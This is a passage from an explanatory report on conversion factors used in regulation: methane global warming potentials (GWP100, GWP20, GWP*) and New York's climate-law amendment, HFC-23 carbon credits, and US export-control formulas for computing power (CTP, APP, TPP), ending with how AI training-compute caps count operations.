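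Among other facilities, one that emits 3,000 tonnes of CO2 reaches the reporting threshold with 83 tonnes of methane under the old factor and 250 tonnes under the new one. Facilities with the same CO2 emissions and methane emissions between those amounts would leave the reporting system. Above a second threshold, 25,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, a facility must pay an outside firm to verify its figures. A facility that emits 3,000 tonnes of CO2 reaches that threshold with 262 tonnes of methane under the old factor and 786 under the new one.

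Trinity Consultants raises the possibility that the department will lower the thresholds to keep roughly the same firms in the system. This would work only in part, because a single threshold cannot undo a change in the relative weight of two gases. A source that emits only methane used to reach the threshold at 119 tonnes, which now counts as about 3,300 tonnes of CO2e. Lowering the threshold to 3,300 would capture that source again, but also every facility that emits between 3,300 and 10,000 tonnes of pure CO2, none of which had to report on that basis before.

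The effect on the statewide figures is much larger, but the switch to GWP100 accounts for only part of it. New York's 2023 emissions were 354 million tonnes of CO2e under the original law's accounting and 191 million, or 46 per cent less, under the UN's, which is close to the new method. The state's cut since 1990 was 14.8 per cent under the original law's accounting and 24 per cent under the UN's. The original law also counted emissions from producing and transporting imported fossil fuels outside the state, but the amendment excludes them. According to Columbia Law School, this exclusion does more than the new horizon to make natural gas look cleaner.

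The state's limit for 2030 was 245.87 million tonnes. If the department applied the new accounting without recalculating the limit, New York would already be 55 million tonnes below it. BCLP, a third law firm, expects the department to recalculate the limit (*New York State Amends the Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act*, 2026).

Supporters of the amendment point to consistency and cost. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Budget Amends the State's Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act* describes the new accounting as aligning with other jurisdictions and accepted international practice. Bloomberg Government's *New York Green Advocates Reckon With Climate Loss to Hochul* reports that the governor's office defended the budget's climate changes as a way to keep costs down. Columbia Law School calls the changes a rollback because they bring the state closer to its targets on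 paper without reducing any emissions. Making New York's figures comparable with everyone else's is a benefit. But a new time horizon can lower energy bills only if it lets the state do less to cut emissions, so the cost argument is an argument for weaker limits.

The choice of horizon also affects what "net zero" requires. Some methane emissions are very hard to eliminate, and a state that promises net zero has to balance them by removing CO2 from the air. If the dairy farm eliminated its CO2 emissions but kept its herd, someone would have to remove 4,200 tonnes of CO2 a year under GWP100, or 12,600 under GWP20. DeLessio, in *Science Notes*, points out that even the smaller amount would make global temperatures peak and then fall. Using GWP20 would in theory make them fall faster, but the larger removals could make net zero harder to reach.

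### A factor that follows the trend

Steady methane emissions add little further warming, yet a steady herd needs thousands of tonnes of CO2 removal every year. GWP* is an attempt to fix this apparent mismatch. In "Demonstrating GWP*", Lynch, Cain and colleagues (2020) start from the observation that a permanent rise in methane emissions acts like a single release of CO2, because both raise the amount of heat trapped to a new level and keep it there. If a farm permanently raises its methane emissions by one tonne a year, the equivalent is a one-off release of 100 × GWP100 tonnes of CO2, or 2,800 tonnes with a factor of 28.

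GWP* spreads that release over 20 years and adds a smaller term for the current rate of emissions, because the climate takes a long time to finish responding to past increases:

E* = (0.75 × (E_now − E_20) ÷ 20 × 100 + 0.25 × E_now) × GWP100

E_now is this year's methane emissions in tonnes, E_20 is the emissions 20 years ago, and E* is the amount of CO2 that would have a similar effect on temperature. The formula simplifies to:

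E* = (4 × E_now − 3.75 × E_20) × GWP100

GWP* uses the weights 0.75 and 0.25 because they reproduced the warming from methane well across a range of emissions paths. They are not physical constants, and the best values depend on how emissions have changed in the past.

If the dairy farm's herd emitted 150 tonnes of methane a year 20 years ago and still does, the result is (600 − 562.5) × 28, or 1,050 tonnes. If the farm has since cut its methane by 10 per cent, to 135 tonnes, the result is (540 − 562.5) × 28, or −630 tonnes. The table adds other histories for a herd that emitted 150 tonnes 20 years ago, and the case of a new herd.

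| Herd | Methane now (tonnes) | GWP100 (tonnes CO2e) | GWP* (tonnes CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New within the last 20 years | 150 | 4,200 | 16,800 |
| Grew by 10% | 165 | 4,620 | 2,730 |
| Constant | 150 | 4,200 | 1,050 |
| Shrank by 6.25% | 140.6 | 3,940 | 0 |
| Shrank by 10% | 135 | 3,780 | −630 |
| Closed | 0 | 0 | −15,750 |

The shrinking herd scores below zero because its methane leaves the air faster than the herd replaces it. The warming it causes therefore falls, which has a similar effect to removing a little CO2. But the score compares the herd only with its own past emissions. A herd that emits 135 tonnes a year still keeps the planet warmer than it would be with no herd.

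GWP* describes temperature much better than GWP100 does. In a simple climate model, Lynch and colleagues added 4 million tonnes of methane a year, close to the United Kingdom's average emissions, to a standard scenario. Most of the warming came in the first few decades and then levelled off. When they added the CO2 that GWP100 treats as equivalent, the warming kept growing for as long as the emissions continued. In another test, they held emissions of each gas steady for 50 years and phased them out over the next 50. Much of the methane's warming went away while the CO2's remained, and no fixed factor can reproduce both patterns.

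The formula needs only two emissions figures, and countries already have both. But they must report methane separately from long-lived gases, which keep their ordinary GWP100 values, because the formula can't be applied to a single national total in CO2e.

### The dispute over "no additional warming"

Under GWP*, a herd counts as having zero emissions if its methane falls by about 0.3 per cent a year. Farming groups and some governments describe this as causing "no additional warming". In *Q&A*, an explainer for the climate news site Carbon Brief, Dwyer (2025) found that experts on both sides accept the science behind GWP* but disagree about its use in national targets. No country had adopted GWP* for reporting or targets by October 2025, but the idea of no additional warming had already entered policy.

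New Zealand went furthest. Agriculture produces nearly half of its greenhouse gases, and it has a separate target for methane from livestock and other biological sources, so no conversion factor is involved. The target was a cut of 24 to 47 per cent from 2017 levels by 2050. In late 2024 the country's Climate Change Commission recommended raising the minimum to 35 per cent. A government-appointed panel instead calculated how large a cut would avoid additional warming, and arrived at 14 to 15 per cent. In June 2025 climate scientists from several countries warned in an open letter that adopting GWP* would create the expectation that high methane emissions could continue. That October the government lowered the target to 14 to 24 per cent.

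The panel did not use GWP* itself, which would give a cut of about 10 per cent over those 33 years, less than the panel found. The gap may exist partly because methane traps more heat per tonne when there is less of it in the air, so a country's remaining emissions do more harm as other countries cut theirs.

New Zealand's experience shows that a separate target for methane does not settle how much is acceptable. But it lets farmers and scientists argue about that judgement directly, instead of leaving it hidden in a conversion factor. More than 100 countries have also pledged to cut global methane emissions by 30 per cent by 2030, a target that needs no conversion to CO2.

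In December 2024, Ireland's Climate Change Advisory Council proposed that the government consider "temperature neutrality" when setting carbon budgets (limits on the country's total emissions) for 2031 to 2040. The Irish Times reported that the aim was partly to reduce disruption from the country's legal commitment to climate neutrality by 2050. Hannah Daly, a professor at University College Cork, called the approach a free pass for continued high methane emissions. A 2025 modelling study of Ireland also concluded that a target of "no additional warming" was not a sound basis for fair national policy. As of October 2025, the climate minister had not formed a definitive view.

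The main criticism of GWP* is that it rewards countries for having polluted heavily in the past. If a rich country cuts its annual methane emissions from 10 million tonnes to 9 million over 20 years, while a poor one increases its emissions from half a million to 1 million, the rich country's methane counts as 252 million tonnes of CO2e under GWP100 and the poor country's as 28 million. Under GWP*, the figures are −42 million and 59.5 million, so the rich country appears to be cooling the planet even though it emits nine times as much methane. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist at Imperial College London, has made this argument for years. His 2019 study with Carl-Friedrich Schleussner showed that New Zealand goes from a high emitter of methane per person to a low one when the metric changes.

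Myles Allen, one of the scientists who devised GWP*, replies that people already treat CO2 this way. When a country stops emitting CO2, most people are happy to call it climate-neutral, even though its past emissions will keep warming the planet for centuries. A methane source that shrinks by 3 per cent a decade has the same effect on temperature. He thinks a metric should describe the effect of an activity, and governments should decide separately who owes what. Frank Mitloehner, an air-quality researcher at the University of California, Davis, and a prominent advocate of GWP*, adds that the metric also gives a high figure to a source that grows. The new herd's 16,800 tonnes confirm this, but it puts countries that are only now building up their herds at a disadvantage. Mitloehner's research centre gets almost all its funding from industry donations, according to a 2022 New York Times report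 that Dwyer cites.

Allen's comparison is correct about temperature, but it leaves out what each country can still do about its past warming. A country that has stopped emitting CO2 can do little more except remove the gas from the air. A country with a large herd could reverse much of its methane warming within a few decades by shrinking the herd further. It is therefore choosing each year to maintain that warming, and it seems reasonable to ask why it should be entitled to.

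Allen does not use GWP* to defend current herds, and thinks global livestock numbers are unsustainable and need to start falling. Michelle Cain, who helped develop the metric, warned in 2019 about a different misuse. If New Zealand cut its livestock methane by 24 per cent, the cut would count under GWP* as enough cooling to offset the rest of the country's emissions. New Zealand could then declare itself climate-neutral almost at once, although only farmers would have cut their emissions.

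Rogelj suggests applying GWP* to the whole world and then giving each country a methane budget in proportion to its population, which removes the advantage of a high starting point. He objects most strongly to applying it to targets that governments negotiated with GWP100 in mind, because that would change what the targets mean. Net zero under GWP100 makes temperatures peak and decline, but under GWP* it only holds them at the peak, so a country that kept its net-zero target but switched to GWP* would be promising less.

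A carbon price based on GWP* would raise the same fairness problem for individual farms. A farmer who opened a herd like the one in the table would pay for 16,800 tonnes a year, and a farmer who closed one would receive credit for 15,750. Existing farmers would in effect own a right to their past emissions and could sell that right to newcomers.

### The waste gas that was worth more than the product

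HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and an ingredient of non-stick coatings. A plant typically produces 1.5 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 per 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, depending partly on how carefully the operators run the process. The gas has little commercial value, and before credits were introduced for destroying it, plants in developing countries generally released it into the air. The IPCC's second assessment gave it a GWP100 of 11,700.

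Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), projects in developing countries could earn one credit for every tonne of CO2e they prevented, and sell the credits to governments and companies in richer countries. A tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of CO2e, so burning it earned 11,700 credits. The CDM registry listed 19 HFC-23 projects, 11 of them in China. They were expected to earn about 80 million credits a year from destroying less than 7,000 tonnes of gas, and by 2010 they had received more than half of all the credits issued.

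Destroying HFC-23 cost well under one euro per tonne of CO2e, and credits often sold for ten euros or more. A plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of the refrigerant HCFC-22 a year and sells credits at €10 would earn €17.6 million from destroying its HFC-23 if the gas amounted to 1.5 per cent of its output. If the operators let the share rise to 3 per cent, it would earn €35.1 million, or €3.51 per kilogram of refrigerant. Michael Wara (2007) estimated in *Is the global carbon market working?* that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. He calculated that paying for the equipment directly would have cost around €100 million, compared with more than €4.5 billion for the credits.

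The CDM anticipated some of this. It gave credits only to existing plants, only up to each plant's past level of production, and only for HFC-23 up to 3 per cent of output. These limits prevented the worst outcome, new factories built to make waste gas, but a plant below its limits still gained from producing more.

Lambert Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, used the projects' own monitoring data to check whether plants had responded to the crediting rules. Plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. Their HCFC-22 output also seemed to depend mainly on how much of it the rules made eligible. Schneider concluded that some of the claimed reductions were probably not real, since the plants would have produced less HFC-23 without the scheme. He proposed paying only for reductions below an ambitious benchmark, set at the rate a well-run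 plant can achieve.

The pattern was even clearer in Russia, where plants earned credits under a related Kyoto scheme. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, found that every project destroying HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another potent greenhouse gas, raised its production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once doing so could earn more credits. The increases are hard to explain by ordinary changes in demand because they followed the change in the credits plants could claim.

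The European Union was the largest market for credits from destroying HFC-23. In 2011 the European Commission banned their use in the EU's emissions trading system from the start of 2013, along with credits for destroying nitrous oxide from the production of adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon. Companies could still use older credits for a few months to cover their 2012 emissions. The ban took effect just as the Kyoto Protocol moved to the fourth assessment's factors, which raised the global warming potential of HFC-23 from 11,700 to 14,800. A plant would have earned 26 per cent more credits for destroying the same amount of gas.

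A different metric would not have prevented the problem. HFC-23 stays in the air for more than 200 years, so its 20-year factor is also above 10,000, and GWP* treats it as a long-lived gas. The factor was a fair estimate of the heat the gas traps, but it became harmful because the CDM paid the same price for every tonne of CO2e, whatever the reduction cost, and measured reductions against a level of waste the plants could influence. Under a cap on total emissions, a plant that produced more HFC-23 and then destroyed it would have gained nothing.

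Governments eventually dealt with the gas separately. The Kigali Amendment, added to the Montreal Protocol in 2016, requires countries that have joined it to destroy HFC-23 from their plants as far as practicable from 2020, without earning a credit for each tonne. Emissions continued after the credits ended. In *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, Kieran Stanley and colleagues (2020) estimated from air measurements that the world released 15,900 tonnes in 2018, more than in any earlier year, even though China and India had reported that their plants were destroying most of the gas.

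## Export-control formulas that put different computers on one scale

Governments that restrict computer exports have to compare machines as different as a desktop processor and a weapons-laboratory supercomputer. Since 1991 the United States has used three main formulas for this: Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) and Total Processing Performance (TPP). Each turns a machine's speed into one number, and an exporter may need a licence if that number is above a limit.

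All three formulas rate the speed of machines, not the total computation of training runs. But like a compute cap, each must set how much an operation on short numbers counts relative to one on long numbers. The three formulas use very different weights.

### Composite Theoretical Performance

From August 1991 until April 2006, US officials used composite theoretical performance (CTP), which expressed a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) sets out the calculation.

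The exporter began with each "computing element", typically the part of a processor that does arithmetic. For floating-point numbers, its speed was the number of additions or multiplications per second, whichever was higher. For whole numbers, it was usually a third of the number of additions per second. The exporter then multiplied the speed by a factor for word length, the number of bits in each number:

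word-length factor = 1/3 + bits ÷ 96

A 64-bit operation has a factor of 1, a 32-bit operation two-thirds and a 16-bit operation a half. The factor falls more slowly than the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation counts half as much as a 64-bit one even though it handles only a quarter as many bits.

Suppose a processor performs 1,000 million floating-point additions per second on 64-bit numbers, and its speed doubles each time the length of the numbers halves. It scores 1,000 MTOPS at 64 bits, 1,333 at 32 bits and 2,000 at 16 bits. CTP used the highest score, so this processor's rating would be twice its 64-bit score.

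The last step combined the computing elements. If they shared memory, the fastest counted in full and each of the others at 75 per cent. Four of these processors would score 2,000 + 3 × 0.75 × 2,000 = 6,500 MTOPS, the limit above which national-security controls applied in 2001. They would score 3,250 on their 64-bit operations alone. For elements that did not share memory, the weight also depended on the speed of the links between them, and was at most 30 per cent for each element after the 256th.

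In *If you like pointless exercises*, a 1991 opinion column, the computer engineer Gordon Bell attacked CTP while it was still a proposal. He thought the existing measure, the processor data rate, was good enough because engineers could check it by experiment and it was close to the speeds manufacturers advertised. CTP combined several kinds of operation with word lengths and what he called random constants, and no machine could deliver the resulting speed. He expected it to rate real computers too high or too low "at random".

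Bell also objected to how CTP treated short numbers. A machine that did simple logical operations quickly on 16-bit data could score as high as one that did 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Under the 2001 version of the formula, a chip that did only this simple logic would need six times as many operations per second to match the floating-point machine, but a logical operation takes far less circuitry than a 64-bit multiplication. Bell warned that the formula would bring many more companies under export controls, including makers of powerful workstations. As chief scientist of the computer company Stardent, he had an interest in looser controls, but the government later accepted much of his technical case.

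His alternative was to time computers on standard test programs such as Linpack, which solves systems of equations. The government would choose one or two tests to match the use it wanted to control, such as weapons calculations or code-breaking. This would have made the purpose of the control explicit. But test results depend on software as well as hardware, and an exporter who wants a low score has little reason to tune the software.

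Computers soon outpaced the limits, and the US government raised them repeatedly, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress. In 1992 exporters needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. By 2002 they could send computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS to countries such as China and Russia without an individual licence. The government reportedly made the 2002 increase because a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips scored about 190,000 MTOPS.

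Congress's audit office found that officials had raised the limits based on which computers were widely available, and had not clearly stated what national-security interests each limit protected. Engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced US fighter aircraft, on a 958-MTOPS supercomputer, while most new desktop computers in 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. By 2001 the audit office and two expert panels had all recommended abandoning MTOPS.

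### Adjusted Peak Performance

APP replaced CTP in April 2006. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls on arms and related technology, had agreed to the change the previous December. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, explained that ordinary processors had gained multimedia instructions that worked on short numbers. Counting these operations overstated a computer's scientific capability by up to a factor of two, so cheap, widely available machines scored similarly to specialised supercomputers that mattered much more for national security. CTP was also difficult to calculate.

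The new formula counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = sum of (weight × 64-bit operations per second)

The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion operations per second after weighting. Vector processors, whose instructions apply the same calculation to a whole row of numbers, have a weight of 0.9, and all others have a weight of 0.3. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero, even if it is fast at 16-bit arithmetic.

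The weights roughly account for how much of its peak speed each type of computer reaches in practice. Vector machines came close to their peak on the scientific programs that concerned the government, and others usually did not. The bureau called 0.3 "a rough approximation" of how the two types compared.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives worked examples for several machines. In one, an AMD Opteron, an ordinary server processor, runs at 2.6 billion cycles per second and performs two 64-bit operations per cycle. That is 0.0052 trillion operations per second, which a weighting factor of 0.3 converts to 0.00156 weighted teraflops (WT).

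| System | Processors | APP (WT) |
|---|---|---|
| Four-processor Opteron servers linked by Ethernet | Any number | 0.00624 |
| Cray XT3, with Opterons of the same speed | 1,024 | 1.6 |
| Cray X1E, with vector processors | 1,024 | 16.6 |

The general limit was 0.75 WT, and both Cray machines exceeded it. The Ethernet cluster could never reach it, because the rules counted only the fastest server when computers were connected by ordinary networks. With 1,024 processors in 256 servers, the cluster had the same peak speed as the XT3 but 1/256 of its score. Counting only one server had a much larger effect than the weights, which differ only by a factor of three.

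Ordinary networks slow down simulations in which processors constantly exchange results, but hardly by a factor of 256. The exclusion continued earlier practice under CTP. Controlling ordinary parts would also have achieved little, since China already had clusters of them on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. The bureau acknowledged those clusters when it chose the limit of 0.75.

When the formula changed, officials also had to convert other limits to the new unit. For several of them, they found a chip whose CTP matched the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. A limit of 6 MTOPS roughly matched an Intel 386, a chip from the 1980s, so it became 0.00001 WT. The converted limit is about as strict as the old one for computers like the 386, but it can be stricter or looser for computers with a different mix of short and long operations.

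### Total Processing Performance

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that such chips could support China's military modernisation, including through AI applications. The concern with AI changed which operations mattered. Simulations of nuclear explosions generally need 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors can build up over many steps. AI training can use much shorter numbers, and by 2022 most of it used 16 bits.

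The 2022 rule multiplied a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Its definition of a supercomputer also weighted operations by their number of bits. According to KPMG, a system qualified if, within a set volume, it could perform 100 thousand trillion operations per second at 64 bits or 200 thousand trillion at 32 bits. A 32-bit operation therefore counted half as much as a 64-bit one, compared with two-thirds as much under CTP.

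Companies complained that "operation" had no agreed meaning in the industry. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) responded with a more precise formula:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

The speed is measured in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second, and the 2 follows the usual convention of counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. Whole-number and floating-point operations count equally. The formula uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims, without adjusting for utilisation, and excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. A chip with several processing units gets the sum of their scores.

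In the rule's example, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits gives a TPP of 4,800, and so does 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip's score differs between bit lengths, the highest score counts. The next table applies the formula to two NVIDIA chips, using the company's approximate speeds in trillions of operations per second, excluding any gain from skipping zeros.

| Chip | Bit length | Speed | TPP |
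|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 989 | 15,824 |
| H100 | 8 | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 16 | 2,500 | 40,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 8 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 4 | 15,000 | 60,000 |

The H100 scores almost the same at 16 and 8 bits because its speed doubles when the length of the numbers halves. But the newer Blackwell Ultra is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its official score is 60,000 instead of the 40,000 its 16-bit or 8-bit speed would give. The extra 20,000 points are irrelevant to someone who uses the chip only for 8-bit training. CTP had the same weakness, since operations on short numbers could raise a processor's score while doing little for the work the government cared about.

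### How the feared use changed the weights

The next table shows how much one floating-point operation counts under each formula, compared with a 64-bit operation on the same machine.

| Length of numbers | CTP | APP | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 bits | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 bits | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 bits | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 |

TPP gives a single 16-bit operation less weight than CTP did, but most AI chips perform so many operations at 16 bits or fewer that these now determine their scores. An H100 performs about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 4,300, below the 2023 rule's main limit of 4,800. Its TPP at 16 bits is more than three times that limit. In 2006, the bureau treated short operations as a source of "inflation" in the scores. Computers did perform these operations then, but they mattered little for the simulations that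 most worried the government.

These weights would give different totals for the same training run. The imaginary run described earlier, with three-quarters of its 1.2 × 10^24 operations at 8 bits and the rest at 16, comes to 7.5 × 10^23 with TPP's weights, which count an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one. With CTP's weights it comes to 1.05 × 10^24, just above a cap of 10^24, and under APP's rule it comes to zero. Officials designed none of these weights for training runs, so a regulator who used one would also be adopting a judgement about a different danger.

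APP remains in use alongside TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2023 that TPP rates a single chip, while APP rates the combined performance of several. The APP limit was 0.75 WT in 2006. By 2023 it was 29 WT and soon to be 70, according to a commenter. AMD (2026) still published APP values for its server processors in April 2026.

### Chips redesigned to fall below the limits

The 2022 rule controlled a chip only if its speed multiplied by bit length was at least 4,800 and it exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions, with a product of 4,992 (312 × 16) and links that ran at 600 gigabytes per second.

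NVIDIA responded with the A800, a version for China that was just as fast at 16-bit arithmetic but had its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, so it did not need a licence under the new chip rule. NVIDIA also slowed the H100's links from 900 gigabytes per second to 400 and sold the result as the H800. Slower links make it harder to train one model on thousands of chips, but developers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data.

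A year later, the bureau reported that some chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. The 2023 rule dropped link speed from the definition, so it covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and the H800.

The bureau also wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. It added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only the parts of the chip made with advanced, non-flat transistors count towards the area. The strictest controls apply to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. A second tier covers less powerful chips:

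- a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800, with a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92
- a TPP of at least 1,600, with a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92

A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres would have a density of 6.7 and fall into the strictest tier. At 500 square millimetres, its density would be 4 and it would fall into the second tier. At 700, its density would be 2.9 and neither tier would apply. A manufacturer can therefore escape the controls by spreading the same performance over more silicon, but this makes each chip more expensive to produce.

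NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, was below these limits too. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400, and its large area keeps its performance density below 3.2. But it can read data from its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the original H100. TPP doesn't measure memory speed, which matters a great deal when a trained model generates text, because the chip has to keep fetching the model's parameters.

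Central processors, the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software, would also need a licence if they crossed the formula's thresholds, according to CSET's *A Growing Yard*, an analysis by a Georgetown University research centre. The bureau seems not to have intended this, or not to have expected it for some years. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt below a TPP of 4,800, which protects many gaming products.

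### From rating chips to limiting quantities

In 2025 the United States also used TPP to limit how much computing capacity a buyer could receive. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) let an exporter send up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips a year to a single recipient without an individual licence. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit was equivalent to about 1,700 H100s. The exception was part of a wider framework that set different TPP allowances for different groups of countries, as IDSA's *Computational Resource Control* describes. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

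A quota of this kind makes chips interchangeable, just as a cap in CO2e makes gases interchangeable. A buyer could choose 1,700 H100s or about 450 Blackwell Ultras. The choice would depend partly on the buyer's work, because 4-bit operations would count against the quota even if the buyer had no use for them.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed US policy on selling chips to China by moving some license applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X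 has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so it falls just within both limits.

The rule sets separate limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, so it needs no conversion factor between them, just as separate targets for methane and CO2 need none. It also closes the loophole used for the A800. The 2022 control covered only chips that reached both of its limits, so a manufacturer could avoid it by reducing either speed. Under the 2026 rule, a chip that is over both limits has to come down on both to qualify. This makes the rule somewhat rigid, since a chip slightly above one limit fails even if it is far below the other and less useful overall.

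A qualifying chip still needs a licence. Before export, an independent US laboratory must check samples to confirm the chip's TPP and memory bandwidth. The exporter must also show that the total TPP it sends to China and Macau will be no more than half the total TPP it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. Because this comparison covers only chips of the same model, counting chips would give the same result as adding up their TPP.

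## What a training operation is counted for

The export-control formulas weighted operations by the kinds of computing officials feared, such as weapons simulations or AI. Anyone designing a compute cap has to make a similar decision. GWP treats amounts of different gases as equal when they trap the same heat, but the definition of a FLOP doesn't specify what should make two training operations equal. They could count as equal if they do the same arithmetic, use the same resources, or add the same amount to the model's capabilities.

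### Arithmetic performed

The simplest rule gives every operation a factor of 1, so the total is the number of operations. Developers can calculate it before training starts, and it doesn't depend on which chips they buy. The European Commission chose training compute for its guidelines partly because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily.

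An operation is not a natural unit of arithmetic. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers takes far more circuitry than adding two 4-bit numbers, and a rule that counts each as one operation ignores that difference. A rule that weighted operations by bit length, as total processing performance (TPP) does, would measure arithmetic just as accurately but produce different totals.

The count also depends on which kinds of arithmetic the law covers. The EU's AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, while a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, covered "integer or floating-point operations". Under a literal reading of the Act, a model trained entirely with integer operations would have a count of zero. Heim and Koessler recommend that the EU refer simply to "operations".

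Arithmetic operations do no harm in themselves, so a plain count of them has the same weakness as the dairy farm's 3,150 tonnes of mixed gas. The total is correct, but a regulator still has to show that it tracks something worth limiting.

### Resources used

Two operations could instead count as equal if they use the same chip time or energy, or cost the same. On an H100, an 8-bit operation takes half the chip time of a 16-bit one, so its factor based on chip time would be 0.5. A factor based on energy would depend on how much electricity each operation uses, and one based on cost would depend on the price of renting the chip.

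Limiting resources suits a regulator who wants to know who could carry out a large training run. Inspectors can find chips and power supplies more easily than they can observe operations. But a fixed limit allows more computation as hardware improves. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, and cited research showing that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that rate, a $70 million cap would permit nearly 4 × 10^26 operations four years later.

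Developers can also swap one resource for another. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, give the example of training data. A developer can pay people to write text, which is expensive but takes no computation, or generate it with a model, which is cheap but takes a lot. They recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger a law's requirements.

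California's legislature combined operations and cost differently in a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) explain in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the bill's main test covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a run slightly above 10^26 would have cost less than that and escaped the test. Their cost estimate was a low one, but falling prices would have let larger runs escape each year.

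### Capability added

A cap exists because of what the finished model might be able to do, so it seems natural to treat two operations as equal if they improve the model by the same amount. The conversion factor would then be a ratio:

factor = capability gained from one more operation of this kind ÷ capability gained from one more 16-bit operation

Capability is the closest counterpart to heat in GWP. But a kilogram of methane traps the same heat whoever emits it, while the capability gained from an extra operation varies between training runs. An extra operation may add a lot when the developer has plenty of fresh data, and very little when the model has already seen the same text many times.

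Capability also has no single unit. Suppose an operation in a new number format adds 90 per cent as much as a 16-bit operation to a model's coding score, but 60 per cent as much to its mathematics score. Its conversion factor could be 0.9 or 0.6, and someone would have to decide which ability the cap is meant to limit.

### Five sets of rules and their purposes

Most bodies that have written counting rules cite capability, but they want the count for different reasons. The Frontier Model Forum wants safety measures to be proportionate to what a model can do. It would prefer thresholds based directly on capability, but accepts compute as a stand-in until better tests are ready.

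The European Commission wrote its guidelines to help companies work out whether the AI Act's duties apply to them. The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but there are exceptions. For example, a company doesn't have to count experiments that lead to a more efficient training method, even though they improve the model, because the benefit comes through what its staff learned. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law.

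The EU amended the AI Act in May 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, links the amendments to missing technical standards and the difficulty of setting up national governance, neither of which concerns how companies count compute. By October the Commission had not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models, so companies had no official European standard for counting compute. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to comply, which makes a mistaken count more serious.

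In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advised the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, on how to set and check the threshold. They want it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, so they recommend raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the current figure covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

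Casper and colleagues mainly want to stop companies from gaming the count. They would include nearly all the compute a developer uses to produce the final system, including the compute used to train a larger model that teaches a smaller one. Their main exception on policy grounds is work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. This work uses chips like any other training, but they argue that counting it would discourage it.

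The MIRI draft is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Its limit of 10^24 FLOP must keep every permitted model below a dangerous level, and inspectors from rival governments must be able to verify the count.

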